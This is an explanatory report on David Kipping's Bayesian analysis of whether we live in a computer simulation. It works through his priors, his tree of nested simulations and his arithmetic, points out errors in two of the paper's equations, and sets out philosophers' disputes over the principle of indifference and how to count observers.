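# David Kipping's Bayesian analysis of the simulation argument

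## The simulation argument and the question Kipping asked

The simulation argument concerns the chance that our world is a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published it in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. It starts from the possibility that a far-future civilization with vast computing power might run detailed simulations of its own past, with conscious people in them who believe their surroundings are real. If the civilization ran a great many, the simulated people would far outnumber the people of the original history. Since nobody inside a good simulation could tell it from reality, each of us would have to wonder which group we belong to.

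David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, tried to quantify that worry in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, published in the journal *Universe* in August 2020. He calculated that the probability that we live in a simulation is slightly less than one half, and that it approaches one half as the assumed number of simulations grows. But if humanity ever starts making simulations with conscious inhabitants, he found, that probability jumps to almost 1.

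The first result looks like a rebuttal of Bostrom. It isn't one, because Bostrom never claimed that we are probably in a simulation.

### Bostrom's three propositions

In Bostrom's vocabulary a civilization is posthuman once it has the technology to run faithful simulations of its ancestors, minds included. He argues that at least one of these propositions must be true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level of development ever reach the posthuman stage.
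2. Almost no posthuman civilizations care to run simulations of their own history.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

Behind the list is a short formula. Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilizations with an interest in simulating their ancestors, and M the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs. Averaged over all civilizations, including the many that run none, each real history then comes with f_P × f_I × M simulated ones. If a simulated history holds about as many people as a real one, the number of people per history cancels out, and the simulated share of all people is

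f_sim = (f_P × f_I × M) / (f_P × f_I × M + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the real history.

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one posthuman civilization in a hundred is interested in its ancestors, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so the simulated share is 100/101, or about 99 percent, even though both fractions are small. With M still at a million, the share falls to 1 percent only if f_P × f_I falls to one in a hundred million, for example if each fraction is one in ten thousand. Bostrom expects M to be enormous, given the computers such a civilization would have. The simulated share can therefore be well below one only if f_P or f_I is very close to zero, meaning that proposition 1 or proposition 2 is true.

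(The cancelling step is less innocent than it looks. It can fail if the civilizations that run simulations had far smaller populations in their early history than the ones that don't. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for this in 2011.)

The formula gives the share of people who are in simulations. Bostrom turns that share into a probability for an individual with what he calls the bland indifference principle. It holds that someone who knows what share of people with experiences like theirs are in simulations, and has no other evidence, should take that share as the probability of being in one. One objection is that we might be early, with all the simulations still to come. Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the simulated people can't tell which generation they are in either, so if everyone guesses that they are early, almost everyone is wrong. The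 podcaster Joe Rogan was not persuaded, and spent the second half of a long conversation with Bostrom on this point in 2019.

One can accept the whole argument without accepting proposition 3, and believe instead that civilizations destroy themselves first or lose interest. Bostrom thinks we have no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions, so each should get a probability that isn't negligible. He assigns a "substantial probability" to the idea that we are in a simulation and generally declines to be more exact, partly because a figure would suggest a precision he doesn't have. He did once give a "gut feeling" of 20 percent to Tierney (2007) for *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, a New York Times column. Bostrom also remarks in the FAQ that people often accept the argument and then say it is obvious which proposition is true, but disagree about which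 one it is. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

### One in billions

The best-known case of such confidence is Elon Musk's. On 1 June 2016 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, took questions at the Code Conference, a technology meeting. According to The Washington Times (2016), he began by saying that forty years earlier the state of the art in video games was Pong, two rectangles and a dot, and that millions of people now play together in photorealistic 3-D worlds. The Conversation's *Elon Musk says we're probably living in a computer simulation* quotes the rest of his reasoning. He argued that if games improve at any rate at all, even a thousandth of the present one, then 10,000 years from now they will be indistinguishable from reality and will run on billions of set-top boxes and computers. It would seem to follow, he concluded, "that the odds that we're in base reality is one in billions".

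Base reality here means the one world that nobody simulated. In Bostrom's formula, Musk sets M at a few billion and implicitly sets f_P and f_I at or near one. His arithmetic is correct given those inputs, but he leaves out any chance that the inputs are wrong. The Conversation's article also blurs the distinction between correct arithmetic and correct inputs when it then says that Bostrom "drew the same conclusion in 2003".

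This annoyed Kipping. He told the reporter for Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* that Musk would be right if Bostrom's first two propositions were known to be false. "How can you assume that?" he asked. In the paper, he traces the mistake to the habit of counting simulated and unsimulated worlds and treating the ratio as the probability that we are in a simulation. But the ratio describes our situation only if the simulated worlds exist, or will exist, and nobody knows whether they do.

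Some physicists have argued for proposition 1 on the grounds that nobody could simulate a universe like ours. Ringel and Kovrizhin, for instance, argued in 2017 that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Kipping doesn't think such results can decide the question. If we are in a simulation, the physics we know is part of it, and we may learn little from it about the limits on a computer outside. The simulators would also not need to reproduce every particle, only what people observe. Bostrom makes this second point too, and compares it to how game engines draw only what the player can see. Since physics can't rule simulations out and there is no evidence yet that anyone will make them, Kipping treats their existence as an unknown and gives it a probability.

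He does this by reducing the three propositions to two hypotheses. He reasons that under both propositions 1 and 2, whether from inability or choice, nobody makes simulated realities, meaning computed worlds with conscious inhabitants whose experience is like ours. He calls this the physical hypothesis, H_P. The simulation hypothesis, H_S, is that simulated realities do get made. H_P is stricter than Bostrom's first two propositions, which allow a few simulations because "very close to zero" isn't zero.

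Bostrom, like most writers, uses "simulation hypothesis" for the claim that we are in a simulation. Kipping's second hypothesis, H_S, has the same name but is a weaker claim, because base reality also exists under H_S and we might be living in it. From here on, this report uses the phrase in Kipping's sense. Kipping asks how probable it is that our reality is simulated, given that we don't know whether H_P or H_S is true.

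### The Bayesian vocabulary

Kipping studies planets and moons around other stars, a field where data are scarce and much depends on statistics. He also explains the subject to a wide audience on the YouTube channel Cool Worlds. In *Can we know if our universe is a simulation?*, he likens the simulation question to one from his own field, whether life exists elsewhere in the universe, when our only evidence is that it started here. He still works on such problems. *Astrobiology's Looming Statistical Crisis* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a new paper by Kipping on how hard it is to reach a firm answer about alien life from few samples.

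For both, Kipping uses Bayesian inference, named after the 18th-century minister Thomas Bayes. It treats probability as a degree of confidence and gives a rule for updating that confidence when evidence comes in. An example set on a railway platform shows the parts of the method.

A commuter walking to the station thinks, based on last night's news, that there is a 20 percent chance the train drivers are on strike. That is her *prior*, the probability she gives a hypothesis before she sees the evidence. She then finds the platform almost empty. She estimates that the chance of this is 60 percent on a strike day and 10 percent on a normal day at this hour. These two figures are *likelihoods*, and each is the probability of the evidence if a particular hypothesis is true. Their ratio, 60/10 = 6, is the *Bayes factor*, which means that an almost empty platform is six times as probable on a strike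 day as on a normal day.

By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. Her prior odds on a strike were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by six gives odds of 6 to 4, so her *posterior*, the probability of a strike after the evidence, is 60 percent.

Some evidence doesn't change the odds. Suppose it is also raining, and that rain is just as common on strike days as on normal ones. The Bayes factor for rain is then 1, and multiplying her odds of a strike by 1 leaves them unchanged. This case matters more for Kipping's calculation than the case where the evidence does change the odds.

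So far the commuter has a probability for a strike, but what she wants to know is whether a train will come in the next ten minutes. If there is a strike, the chance is 10 percent. If there isn't, it is 90 percent. *Bayesian model averaging* means working out the answer under each hypothesis and then averaging the answers, with the posteriors as weights:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 6% + 36% = 42%

A traveller who had never heard of the strike would have said 90 percent. That figure is correct if the day is normal, but it is a bad guide to whether a train is coming. Kipping makes the same kind of objection to "one in billions", which assumes H_S but is presented as the overall answer. In his problem, H_P and H_S correspond to the normal day and the strike, and "are we in base reality?" corresponds to "is a train coming?"

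The 42 percent also depends on the prior. If the commuter had missed the news and had nothing else to go on, she might use the *principle of indifference*, which gives alternatives equal probability when nothing favours any of them, and start with a 50 percent chance of a strike. After seeing the same empty platform, she would put the odds of a strike at 6 to 1, about 86 percent, and her chance of a train at roughly 21 percent, half the original figure. Kipping also starts from the principle of indifference and gives H_P and H_S one half each, a choice that Bostrom has called "rather shaky".

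### How the result became "50–50"

The paper reached the public in mid-October 2020 through a story in Scientific American. The story's full headline included both a question and its answer, "Chances Are about 50–50". MacDailyNews (2020) had reposted part of the story by 15 October. Boing Boing's *New research* reported "a 50-50 chance we're living in a simulation" and promised an explanation of how to find out.

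"About 50–50" is a close enough summary of the first result, but it omits that Kipping's figure is always below one half. In his popular account of the work, he asks readers to treat the figure as an absolute upper limit, since he thinks a hypothesis as elaborate as H_S probably deserves a prior below one half. A headline with "50–50" in it makes the figure read like a best estimate, as if someone had measured it. One reader commented under the Boing Boing post that it made Bayesian inference look like an objective tool by leaving out the priors, but acknowledged that Scientific American had not made that mistake. The magazine's story explains that each hypothesis starts at one half, "much as if one were to flip a coin", and reports the second result, the jump to near certainty, which the headline leaves out.

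Bostrom told the magazine that he accepted the result with some caveats. He saw no conflict with his own argument, which asserts only that one of the three propositions is true. Musk no longer puts the chance that we are in base reality at one in billions. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) reports that he put the chance that we are in a simulation at 50 percent on the podcast The Builders in October 2026.

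## Counting the realities and calculating the odds

To calculate the probability that we are in base reality, Kipping needs its value under H_P, its value under H_S, and a weight for each hypothesis. Under H_P the probability is 1, because base reality is the only reality. Under H_S it depends on the number of simulated realities, which he has to model because nobody has ever observed one.

### Three propositions, two hypotheses

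Kipping merges propositions 1 and 2 into H_P because in both cases there are no simulated realities, and he defines H_S as its negation. Exactly one of H_P and H_S must be true, so their probabilities add up to 1.

The formula in Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) allows all three original propositions to be true at once, although Kipping calls them "mutually exclusive". For example, if f_P and f_I are both one in ten thousand and each interested civilization runs ten billion simulations, the simulated share is still 99 percent.

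H_S is also broader than proposition 3, though Kipping treats them as equivalent. H_S is true even if only one simulation ever runs. It is also true if just one of a million unsimulated civilizations makes simulations, say 310 of them, in which case only 0.03 percent of all histories are simulated. Kipping's model excludes that case because it puts a single civilization in base reality and has that civilization do the simulating. The exclusion raises the calculated probability that we are simulated, which is tolerable because he presents the result as the most generous figure.

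### The family tree

Kipping arranges the realities under H_S in a family tree. At the top is the base civilization, generation g = 1, which makes λ (lambda) simulated realities. These are generation 2. A fraction p of them make λ simulated realities each, which form generation 3, and so on down to generation G, where the simulating stops. (He calls a reality parous if it makes simulated realities and nulliparous if it doesn't.)

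The only feature Kipping more or less takes for granted is the single reality at the top, where the base civilization's computer ultimately runs everything beneath it. Bostrom had also considered stacked simulations, and found it "somewhat obscure" whether the stack must have a base level at all.

The limit G follows from the finite power of that computer. If the base civilization divides the power among λ simulations, each gets 1/λ of it, and part of that goes into generating the simulated surroundings. A simulation in generation g therefore has less than 1/λ^(g−1) of the original power available. With λ = 10, that is under a tenth for generation 2 and under a thousandth for generation 4. At some depth the inhabitants can no longer build a computer able to simulate conscious beings, though they may still run other impressive programs.

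Kipping keeps λ and p constant at every level, though he concedes that they too might shrink in deeper simulations. Deeper simulations could be smaller or coarser and still seem real to the people in them, and people modelled on their makers might have similar reasons to simulate. He also sees no justification for a more complicated model of something we know so little about. For the same reason, he has every simulating reality make exactly λ others, although a more realistic model would draw the number at random.

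The tree contains all the realities that will ever exist. A simulation can run fast or slowly, or be paused, so time inside it need not match time in its makers' reality. Kipping therefore thinks it makes little sense to ask which realities exist at a given moment.

### From one reality to 311

Generation 2 has λ realities, and pλ of them make simulations. Each of those makes λ more, so generation 3 has pλ × λ = pλ² realities. A fraction p of these make λ each, which gives p²λ³ in generation 4. Every step down multiplies the number by pλ, so the size of generation g is

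n_g = p^(g−2) × λ^(g−1)

The total number of simulated realities, N, is the sum of these sizes from generation 2 to generation G. It is a geometric series, and as long as pλ isn't exactly 1, it adds up to

N = λ × ((pλ)^(G−1) − 1) / (pλ − 1)

Take λ = 10, p = 0.5 and G = 4, which keeps the numbers small enough to check by hand.

| Generation | Realities | Of these, how many make simulations |
|---|---|---|
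| 1 (base reality) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 250 | 0 |

There are 10 + 50 + 250 = 310 simulated realities. The formula gives the same total, 10 × (125 − 1) / 4 = 310. Including base reality, there are 311 realities, and 250 of them, about 80 percent, are in the last generation. Kipping shows that whenever pλ is much larger than 1, most realities are in the last generation.

If H_S is true and we have no evidence of where we are in the tree, the probability that we are in base reality is 1/(N+1), here 1/311. This calculation gives each reality the same weight, however many people live in it. Kipping argues that counting people instead would make no noticeable difference if they are spread evenly over the realities.

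### "I think, therefore I am"

Kipping weights the two hypotheses using Bayes' theorem, which needs a piece of evidence. He looks for evidence that even a complete sceptic would accept, and settles on Descartes' "I think, therefore I am", which he takes to mean that we are self-aware beings living in some kind of reality, simulated or not. The number of humans who have lived so far would not meet this standard. If we are in a simulation, our memories and our records of those people may be part of it, and the whole world could have started running a few minutes ago.

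He then asks how probable that evidence is under each hypothesis. Under H_P there is one reality, with conscious people in it, and the probability is 1. Under H_S the probability is also 1, he reasons, since every simulation in the tree is a reality to its inhabitants. The Bayes factor is therefore 1/1 = 1. Like the rain on the commuter's platform, our existence leaves the odds where they were. (Some philosophers would object here that H_S implies 311 realities in which we could find ourselves and H_P only one.)

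With a prior of one half for each hypothesis, the posteriors are also one half.

### The average

The probability that we are in base reality is now

P(base) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/(N+1) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N+1))

In the example, the probability that we are in base reality is 1/2 + 1/622, or about 0.5016, and the probability that we are in a simulation is the remaining 0.4984. Almost all of the probability of base reality comes from H_P. The chance that H_S is true and we are still in base reality contributes only 0.0016.

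Someone who assumes H_S from the start drops H_P from the average and gets a 1/311, or 0.3 percent, chance that we are not simulated, and so a 99.7 percent chance that we are, using the same tree and the same count. The popular near-certainty arises in this way, and Musk's "one in billions" is the same calculation with N in the billions. Kipping checked whether the gap between his answer and the popular one came from an extra piece of evidence in his first calculation, that we have made no simulated realities ourselves. Removing it hardly changed the Bayes factor, so he attributes the gap to comparing H_S with H_P.

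This is consistent with Bostrom's bland indifference principle, which applies to someone who knows the simulated share. Here the share is unknown. It is zero if H_P is true and, in the example, 310/311 if H_S is true. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 155/311, which is 0.4984 again.

### How much the tree matters

The answer depends surprisingly little on most of the calculation's many invented quantities. If the tree has a fifth generation, N rises from 310 to 1,560 and P(base) falls from 0.5016 to 0.5003. With a billion simulations, it is 0.5000000005. H_S requires at least one simulation, and N = 1 gives 0.75. So with even weights, P(base) always lies between one half and three quarters, and it is close to one half for any sizeable tree.

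This greatly weakens a recent objection to the limit G. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, set out a formal theory of universes that simulate one another. He treats universes as computers and proves that, under certain assumptions, a universe can contain a computer that simulates that same universe. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), he also shows that deeper simulations need not be weaker than those above them and that infinite chains of simulations are consistent.

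Wolpert doesn't ask whether such computers are physically possible, however, and his universal computers can always extend their memory. The theorems don't affect Kipping's argument, which is about a civilization with a fixed amount of computing power. If G were infinite, N would grow without limit whenever pλ is at least 1, and P(base) would converge to exactly one half. Universes that simulate each other would be a bigger problem for the argument, because there might be no top to the tree, and "base reality" would have no clear meaning.

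Ignoring chance variation in N affects the result slightly more than Kipping suggests. Suppose N is either 10 or 610, with equal probability, which keeps its average at 310. The probability of base reality under H_S is then the average of 1/11 and 1/611, about 4.6 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the fixed tree. Nearly all of the 4.6 percent comes from the smaller tree, where N is 10. The overall P(base) becomes 0.523, which is still near one half but further from it than before.

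The most important assumption is that simulated people far outnumber real ones under H_S. The computer scientists Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) dispute it in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, which they finished in the same month that Kipping's paper appeared. Like Kipping, they consider simulations nested within simulations, but they also account for the computing power required. When a simulated civilization runs large computers of its own, the level above has to do that computation too, so it can simulate fewer people. Each level therefore has only a fraction of the total population of the level above, and that fraction cannot exceed the efficiency of the simulation. If it takes more than two physical operations to carry out one simulated operation, as they expect, the fraction is below one half and real people outnumber simulated ones.

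To compare the two models with numbers, suppose base reality holds 10 billion people over its history and each level has 40 percent of the population of the level above. Generations 2, 3 and 4 then hold 4 billion, 1.6 billion and 0.64 billion people. Spread over the realities in the example, that is 400 million people in each reality of generation 2, 32 million in generation 3 and fewer than 3 million in generation 4. There are still 310 simulated realities to one base reality, but only 38 percent of all people are simulated. Because the people aren't evenly spread, it matters here whether one counts realities or people, contrary to Kipping's remark that it makes no difference. With even weights on H_P and H_S, counting people would put the probability that we are simulated at about 19 percent.

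Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard get their low ceiling by assuming that simulated civilizations eventually use as much computing power per person as real ones. Simulators could avoid supplying that much power by shutting a simulation down before its inhabitants reach that stage, a possibility Bostrom raised in 2003. The tree would then end at generation 2, with N = λ, and λ could be enormous. So the argument from computing power doesn't establish that simulated people are in the minority, but it does mean that H_S alone can't guarantee they are the majority.

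### Other priors and two slips

The equal weights are easy to replace. Let q be the prior probability of H_S. Because the Bayes factor is 1, q is also the posterior, and the average becomes

P(simulated) = q × N/(N+1)

The fraction N/(N+1) is always below 1, so the probability that we are simulated can never exceed q.

| Prior on H_S (q) | P(simulated), N = 1 | P(simulated), N = 310 | P(simulated), N = 1 billion |
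|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.199 | just under 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.498 | just under 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.897 | just under 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.997 | just under 1 |

We can be simulated only if somebody makes simulations, so the probability that we are simulated can't exceed the probability of H_S, the hypothesis that somebody makes them. To put the odds of base reality at one in a billion, Musk would have to allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance that H_S is false. If that chance is larger, the odds of base reality stay above one in a billion however many set-top boxes run simulations. Whether one half is a sensible value for q is a separate dispute.

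Equation 18 in the published paper contains an error. The Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, as follows from Kipping's equation 11, but equation 18 multiplies them. Kipping's result is still correct because he uses equal priors, which make the prior odds 1. With any other prior, the equation inverts the prior odds. A reader who gives H_S a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, would get posterior odds of 4 to 1 and conclude that we are simulated with a probability of 80 percent, when the correct probability is 20 percent. Equation 25 has the same error.

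The other slip is in the wording of the closing discussion, where Kipping writes that base reality is "still not the favored outcome, with a probability less than 50%". His equation 22 gives base reality a probability above 50 percent for every N, and in the abstract he correctly puts the probability that we are simulated below 50 percent. The slip doesn't affect the calculation, but someone who reads only the discussion would get the result backwards.

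## Choosing the priors and weighing the number of observers

Kipping's probability that we are simulated is just below 50 percent because he gives H_S a prior of 50 percent and no extra weight for containing more realities in which we might find ourselves. Philosophers dispute both choices. Other choices give probabilities from 25 percent to more than 99 percent for the same tree of 311 realities.

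### One third, one half or three quarters

Before anyone can apply the principle of indifference, somebody has to decide what the alternatives are. Bostrom told Scientific American that one could just as well apply the principle to his three original propositions, which would then get one third each. Propositions 1 and 2 both fall under H_P, so H_S is left with one third, and in the running example

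P(simulated) = 1/3 × 310/311 = 0.332

It is just as easy to push the answer up. Kipping leaves λ open, so let us replace H_S with three hypotheses, on which each parous reality makes 10, 20 or 30 simulations. With p and G as before, N is then 310, 2,220 or 7,230. Counting H_P, there are four hypotheses with a quarter each, and

P(simulated) = 1/4 × (310/311 + 2,220/2,221 + 7,230/7,231) = 0.749

With 99 values of λ instead of three, the probability would be about 0.99. These calculations differ only in their list of alternatives. Bostrom objects that one can "get any result one wishes" by dividing the possibilities in a suitable way.

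This is an old difficulty known as Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a car took between one and two hours to drive 60 miles. If all driving times in that range are equally probable, there is a 1/2 chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half, which means the car averaged more than 40 miles an hour. But if all average speeds between 30 and 60 miles an hour are equally probable, the chance that it averaged more than 40 is 2/3. The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, takes the paradox as a reason to doubt that indifference is a principle of rationality.

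Kipping defends indifference as the default when one has no data or leanings either way. There is also a case for his list, since H_S and H_P are a statement and its denial, and λ is a detail within H_S. Statisticians comparing two models commonly give each a prior of one half, then spread that half over the possible values of the model's parameters. Each of the three values of λ would then get one sixth, and P(simulated) would return to just below one half.

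Still, H_S requires both that some civilization becomes able to make simulated realities and that it chooses to. Someone with no leaning on either question could give each an even chance, which would make the prior of H_S one quarter and P(simulated) 0.249.

### Occam's razor

Kipping calls one half an upper limit on the prior for H_S because of Occam's razor, the maxim that the simplest explanation is more likely to be right when other things are equal. He regards H_S as far more complex than H_P, so he thinks its prior should be lower, but he doesn't say by how much. He explains in his popular account that we don't know how many simulations are plausible, or how to describe the complexity of each reality mathematically.

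Bayesian model comparison often penalizes a model with many adjustable quantities automatically, because such a model spreads its predictions over many possible observations and so usually gives less probability to the one that occurs. But in Kipping's first calculation the only observation is that we exist in some kind of reality, and he assigns that a probability of 1 under H_S whatever the values of λ, p and G. H_S therefore receives no automatic penalty, and anyone who wants one has to put it into the prior.

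The size of that penalty depends on whether one counts realities or basic laws of nature. H_S has 311 realities and H_P has one, but H_S may need no more basic laws than H_P, because it requires only one natural universe in which somebody runs a certain kind of program. Nobody would cite simplicity as a reason to think people will never build a bridge across the Bering Strait, and whether anyone will ever make simulated realities likewise seems to depend mostly on technology, motives and the nature of consciousness.

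One half is therefore an upper limit only for someone who already thinks H_S is no more probable than H_P. For everyone else, the limit is still q, their prior for H_S.

### What physics can do to the prior

The physics result in Ringel and Kovrizhin's *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (2017) is so narrow that it does little to help choose a better value for q. Bostrom points out that it concerns one family of methods for simulating quantum systems on classical computers, and that simulators could use quantum computers.

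In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) estimated how much information a simulation would have to hold and how much energy a computer would need to process it, for three simulations of different scope. Simulating the whole visible universe in full detail would take more energy than that universe contains. Starting a fully detailed simulation of the Earth alone would take as much energy as converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy, and each further time step would take about as much again.

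His third case is a coarser simulation of Earth, with just enough detail to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos that pass through the planet. Storing it would take only about as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes. But even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest that physics allows, would need geologically long times to simulate one second.

Edge and Brown (2026) wrote a commentary on Vazza's paper. In a partisan post about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object, as Bostrom does, that simulators could leave out such details until somebody looks. Vazza had anticipated this objection. He thinks that keeping many people's experiences consistent would soon require a detailed model of the planet, at least once they start doing physics experiments. His case against Bostrom's kind of simulation depends on this point, but he gives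 it only a few sentences and no calculation.

Vazza also concedes that his limits apply only to simulators whose physics resembles ours. When he let six physical constants vary at random over 20 orders of magnitude, he found combinations that would make the coarse simulation feasible. Kipping relies on this limitation when he answers physical arguments by saying that the physics we know may hold only inside a simulation.

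A feasibility argument can therefore lower q without bringing it to zero. Suppose that half of the probability of H_S belongs to simulators with our physics and half to simulators with some other physics, and that Vazza's argument completely rules out the first group. H_S is left with 0.25 and H_P with 0.5, so q becomes one third after rescaling. But the even split was invented for this example, and it is hard to see what evidence could replace it.

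Kipping's reply also has a limit. If we are in base reality, the physics we know is the real physics, and its implications for computers apply to the only civilization in his model that could start the tree of simulations. The argument below begins by supposing that we are in base reality.

### Two ways to count observers

In Kipping's calculation, our existence does not change the odds, but some philosophers would count it as evidence for H_S, the hypothesis with more realities. The two views follow from conflicting general rules.

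Under the *self-indication assumption*, a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in our position that it implies. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, each of us should reason as if picked at random from all the observers of some relevant kind who actually exist, so a hypothesis doesn't become more probable just because it implies a larger population.

In one thought experiment, a machine flips a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in room 1. On tails it creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, which look the same. You wake up in one of these rooms, knowing how the machine works but not how the coin landed. By self-indication, tails is now ten times as probable as heads. By self-sampling, the odds are still even, because everyone who exists wakes up in such a room whichever way the coin lands.

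Now you open the door and see that you are in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads and had a one in ten chance if it landed tails, so the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of heads. Someone who uses self-indication therefore goes from 10:1 odds for tails back to even odds, while someone who uses self-sampling goes from even odds to 10:1 for heads.

Both rules have strange consequences. Bostrom's standard example against self-indication is a presumptuous philosopher who tells cosmologists to cancel an experiment, arguing that one of their two theories implies a trillion times as many observers and so must be right. For self-sampling, suppose the machine fills room 1 before it flips the coin. Under this rule, the person in room 1, on learning the room number, should bet at 10 to 1 that the fair coin will land heads, even though nobody has flipped it yet.

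Kipping's calculation follows self-sampling, with H_P as heads and H_S as tails. If one keeps his equal priors and uses self-indication instead, the odds of H_S against H_P become N + 1 to 1, here 311 to 1. H_S then has a probability of 311/312, and the chance of being simulated if it is true is still 310/311, so

P(simulated) = (N+1)/(N+2) × N/(N+1) = N/(N+2) = 310/312

or 99.4 percent. The ceiling at q disappears as well. With a prior of only 0.2 on H_S, self-indication makes the probability that we are simulated 98.4 percent. With equal priors and a billion simulations, the chance of base reality is about two in a billion, close to Musk's figure, and this time nobody has assumed that H_S is true.

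Kipping writes that his results are "robust against the choice of self sampling", but he is referring only to the choice between counting people and counting realities, which affects the weights within H_S. He doesn't discuss self-indication, which changes the weight of H_S relative to H_P.

The disagreement is about what evidence Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" provides. Kipping takes the evidence to be that somebody thinks, which both hypotheses predict with certainty, so the Bayes factor is 1. He doesn't argue for this reading. If the evidence is instead that *I* think, supporters of the self-indication assumption will say that it is more probable the more thinkers there are.

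### One chance in 312

Kipping's choice has a consequence that his paper doesn't mention. If somebody became certain of being in base reality, the choice would affect how probable they should then think it is that anyone ever makes simulated realities.

Before the discovery, the case where H_S is true and we are in base reality had a probability of 1/622, and base reality as a whole had 312/622. Dividing one by the other gives

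P(H_S, given base reality) = 1/(N+2) = 1/312

This case is like room 1. The discovery was certain under H_P but had only a 1 in 311 chance under H_S, so it is strong evidence for H_P.

The inhabitants of base reality might be ready to run simulations. But if they started from Kipping's priors and had no other evidence, they would have to put the odds at 311 to 1 against anyone ever succeeding. With a billion simulations in the model, the odds would be about a billion to one against. Kipping avoids Musk's extreme confidence that we are simulated, but only by being just as confident that an unsimulated civilization will never produce simulations.

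### Thomas's expected ratio

In *Simulation Expectation* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas starts by supposing that we are *not* simulated. What we know about computers and people would then be reliable information about base reality, and we could use it to estimate how many simulated people there will be for each unsimulated one. Thomas proves that, if we have no other relevant evidence, the odds that we are simulated must be at least as high as the expected value of this ratio.

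Within a world, the proof uses the same indifference principle as Bostrom's argument. In Thomas's example, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody is ever simulated and a 10 percent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

If the case where the simulations exist and we are unsimulated gets one unit of probability, the case where there are no simulations gets nine, because it is nine times as probable. The case where we are in one of the simulations gets 100, because simulated people outnumber the others by 100 to 1. That makes 100 units for being simulated and ten for being unsimulated, or odds of 10 to 1. Thomas says "at least" because the example may leave out other ways to be simulated.

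In the running example, suppose that the chance of H_S is one half *given that we are in base reality*, and that every reality has the same number of people. The expected ratio of simulated people to people in base reality is ½ × 310 = 155, so the odds that we are simulated are 155 to 1. That is a probability of 310/312, the same as self-indication gives, although Thomas doesn't assume that rule.

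Kipping's figures satisfy the same inequality. With his numbers, the chance of H_S given base reality is 1/312, so the expected ratio is 310/312, which equals his odds of being simulated. He and Thomas could agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about which probability should be one half.

| Where one half goes | H_S overall | H_S, given base reality | P(simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H_S overall (Kipping) | 1/2 | 1/312 | 0.498 |
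| H_S, given base reality (Thomas's method) | 311/312 | 1/2 | 0.994 |

The right row for the figure therefore depends on how one arrived at it. Suppose a forecaster studies the progress of computers, the risk of extinction and the likely interests of our descendants, and concludes that the chance of simulated realities is about even. She has assumed that the world she studies is the real one, so her estimate belongs in the second row. Kipping's one half expresses ignorance and isn't based on such a study, so he can keep it in the first row, but then he can't defend it by saying that the technological outlook is uncertain.

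Someone who finds odds of 155 to 1 absurd can also reason backwards and conclude that, if we are in base reality, simulations are much less likely than they look. For the odds of being simulated to be even, the probability of H_S given base reality has to fall to 1 in 310, or to one in a billion if a billion simulations are possible. Physical arguments such as Vazza's apply fully here, because we are supposing that our physics is the real one. Even so, assigning such a low probability requires a lot of confidence about what people will do with computers.

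Thomas doesn't argue in any detail that the expected ratio is high. He also has to choose a reference class, the group of people within which he takes the ratio, and provisionally picks people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. A class defined by everything we know would include hardly any simulated people, which would lower the ratio. But any facts left out of the definition may be further evidence about whether we are simulated.

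Thomas's main example is the age and emptiness of the universe. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and was mostly lifeless for much of that time. Simulators would probably only make it look that way, because that would take less work. So if we do know this, we have evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that our evidence may be only that the universe *appears* old and empty, which would also be true in a good simulation.

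### Does reason require any of these rules?

Kipping, Bostrom and Thomas all rely on some form of indifference about where we are within a given world. In the undated draft *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues explore giving less weight to the possibility that we are massively deceived. If simulated people count as deceived, and each gets a tenth of the weight of an undeceived person, the 310 simulated realities have the weight of 31. The chance of base reality under H_S then rises from 1/311 to 1/32, and Kipping's average rises from 0.502 to 0.516.

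A stronger bias would have a larger effect, but Dogramaci and colleagues find that the idea has its own problems. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next person born will be deceived. Given some plausible further assumptions, the bias makes one outcome of the toss more probable than the other before there is any evidence.

Adlam goes further and denies that reason requires any particular way of dividing the probability. If I wake up and don't know the time, I can base my estimate on what I know about the physical process that determined when I woke. No such process makes me one of several people who have exactly the same experiences. Once the facts about all of them are settled, there is no further fact about which one I am that could make a probability right or wrong.

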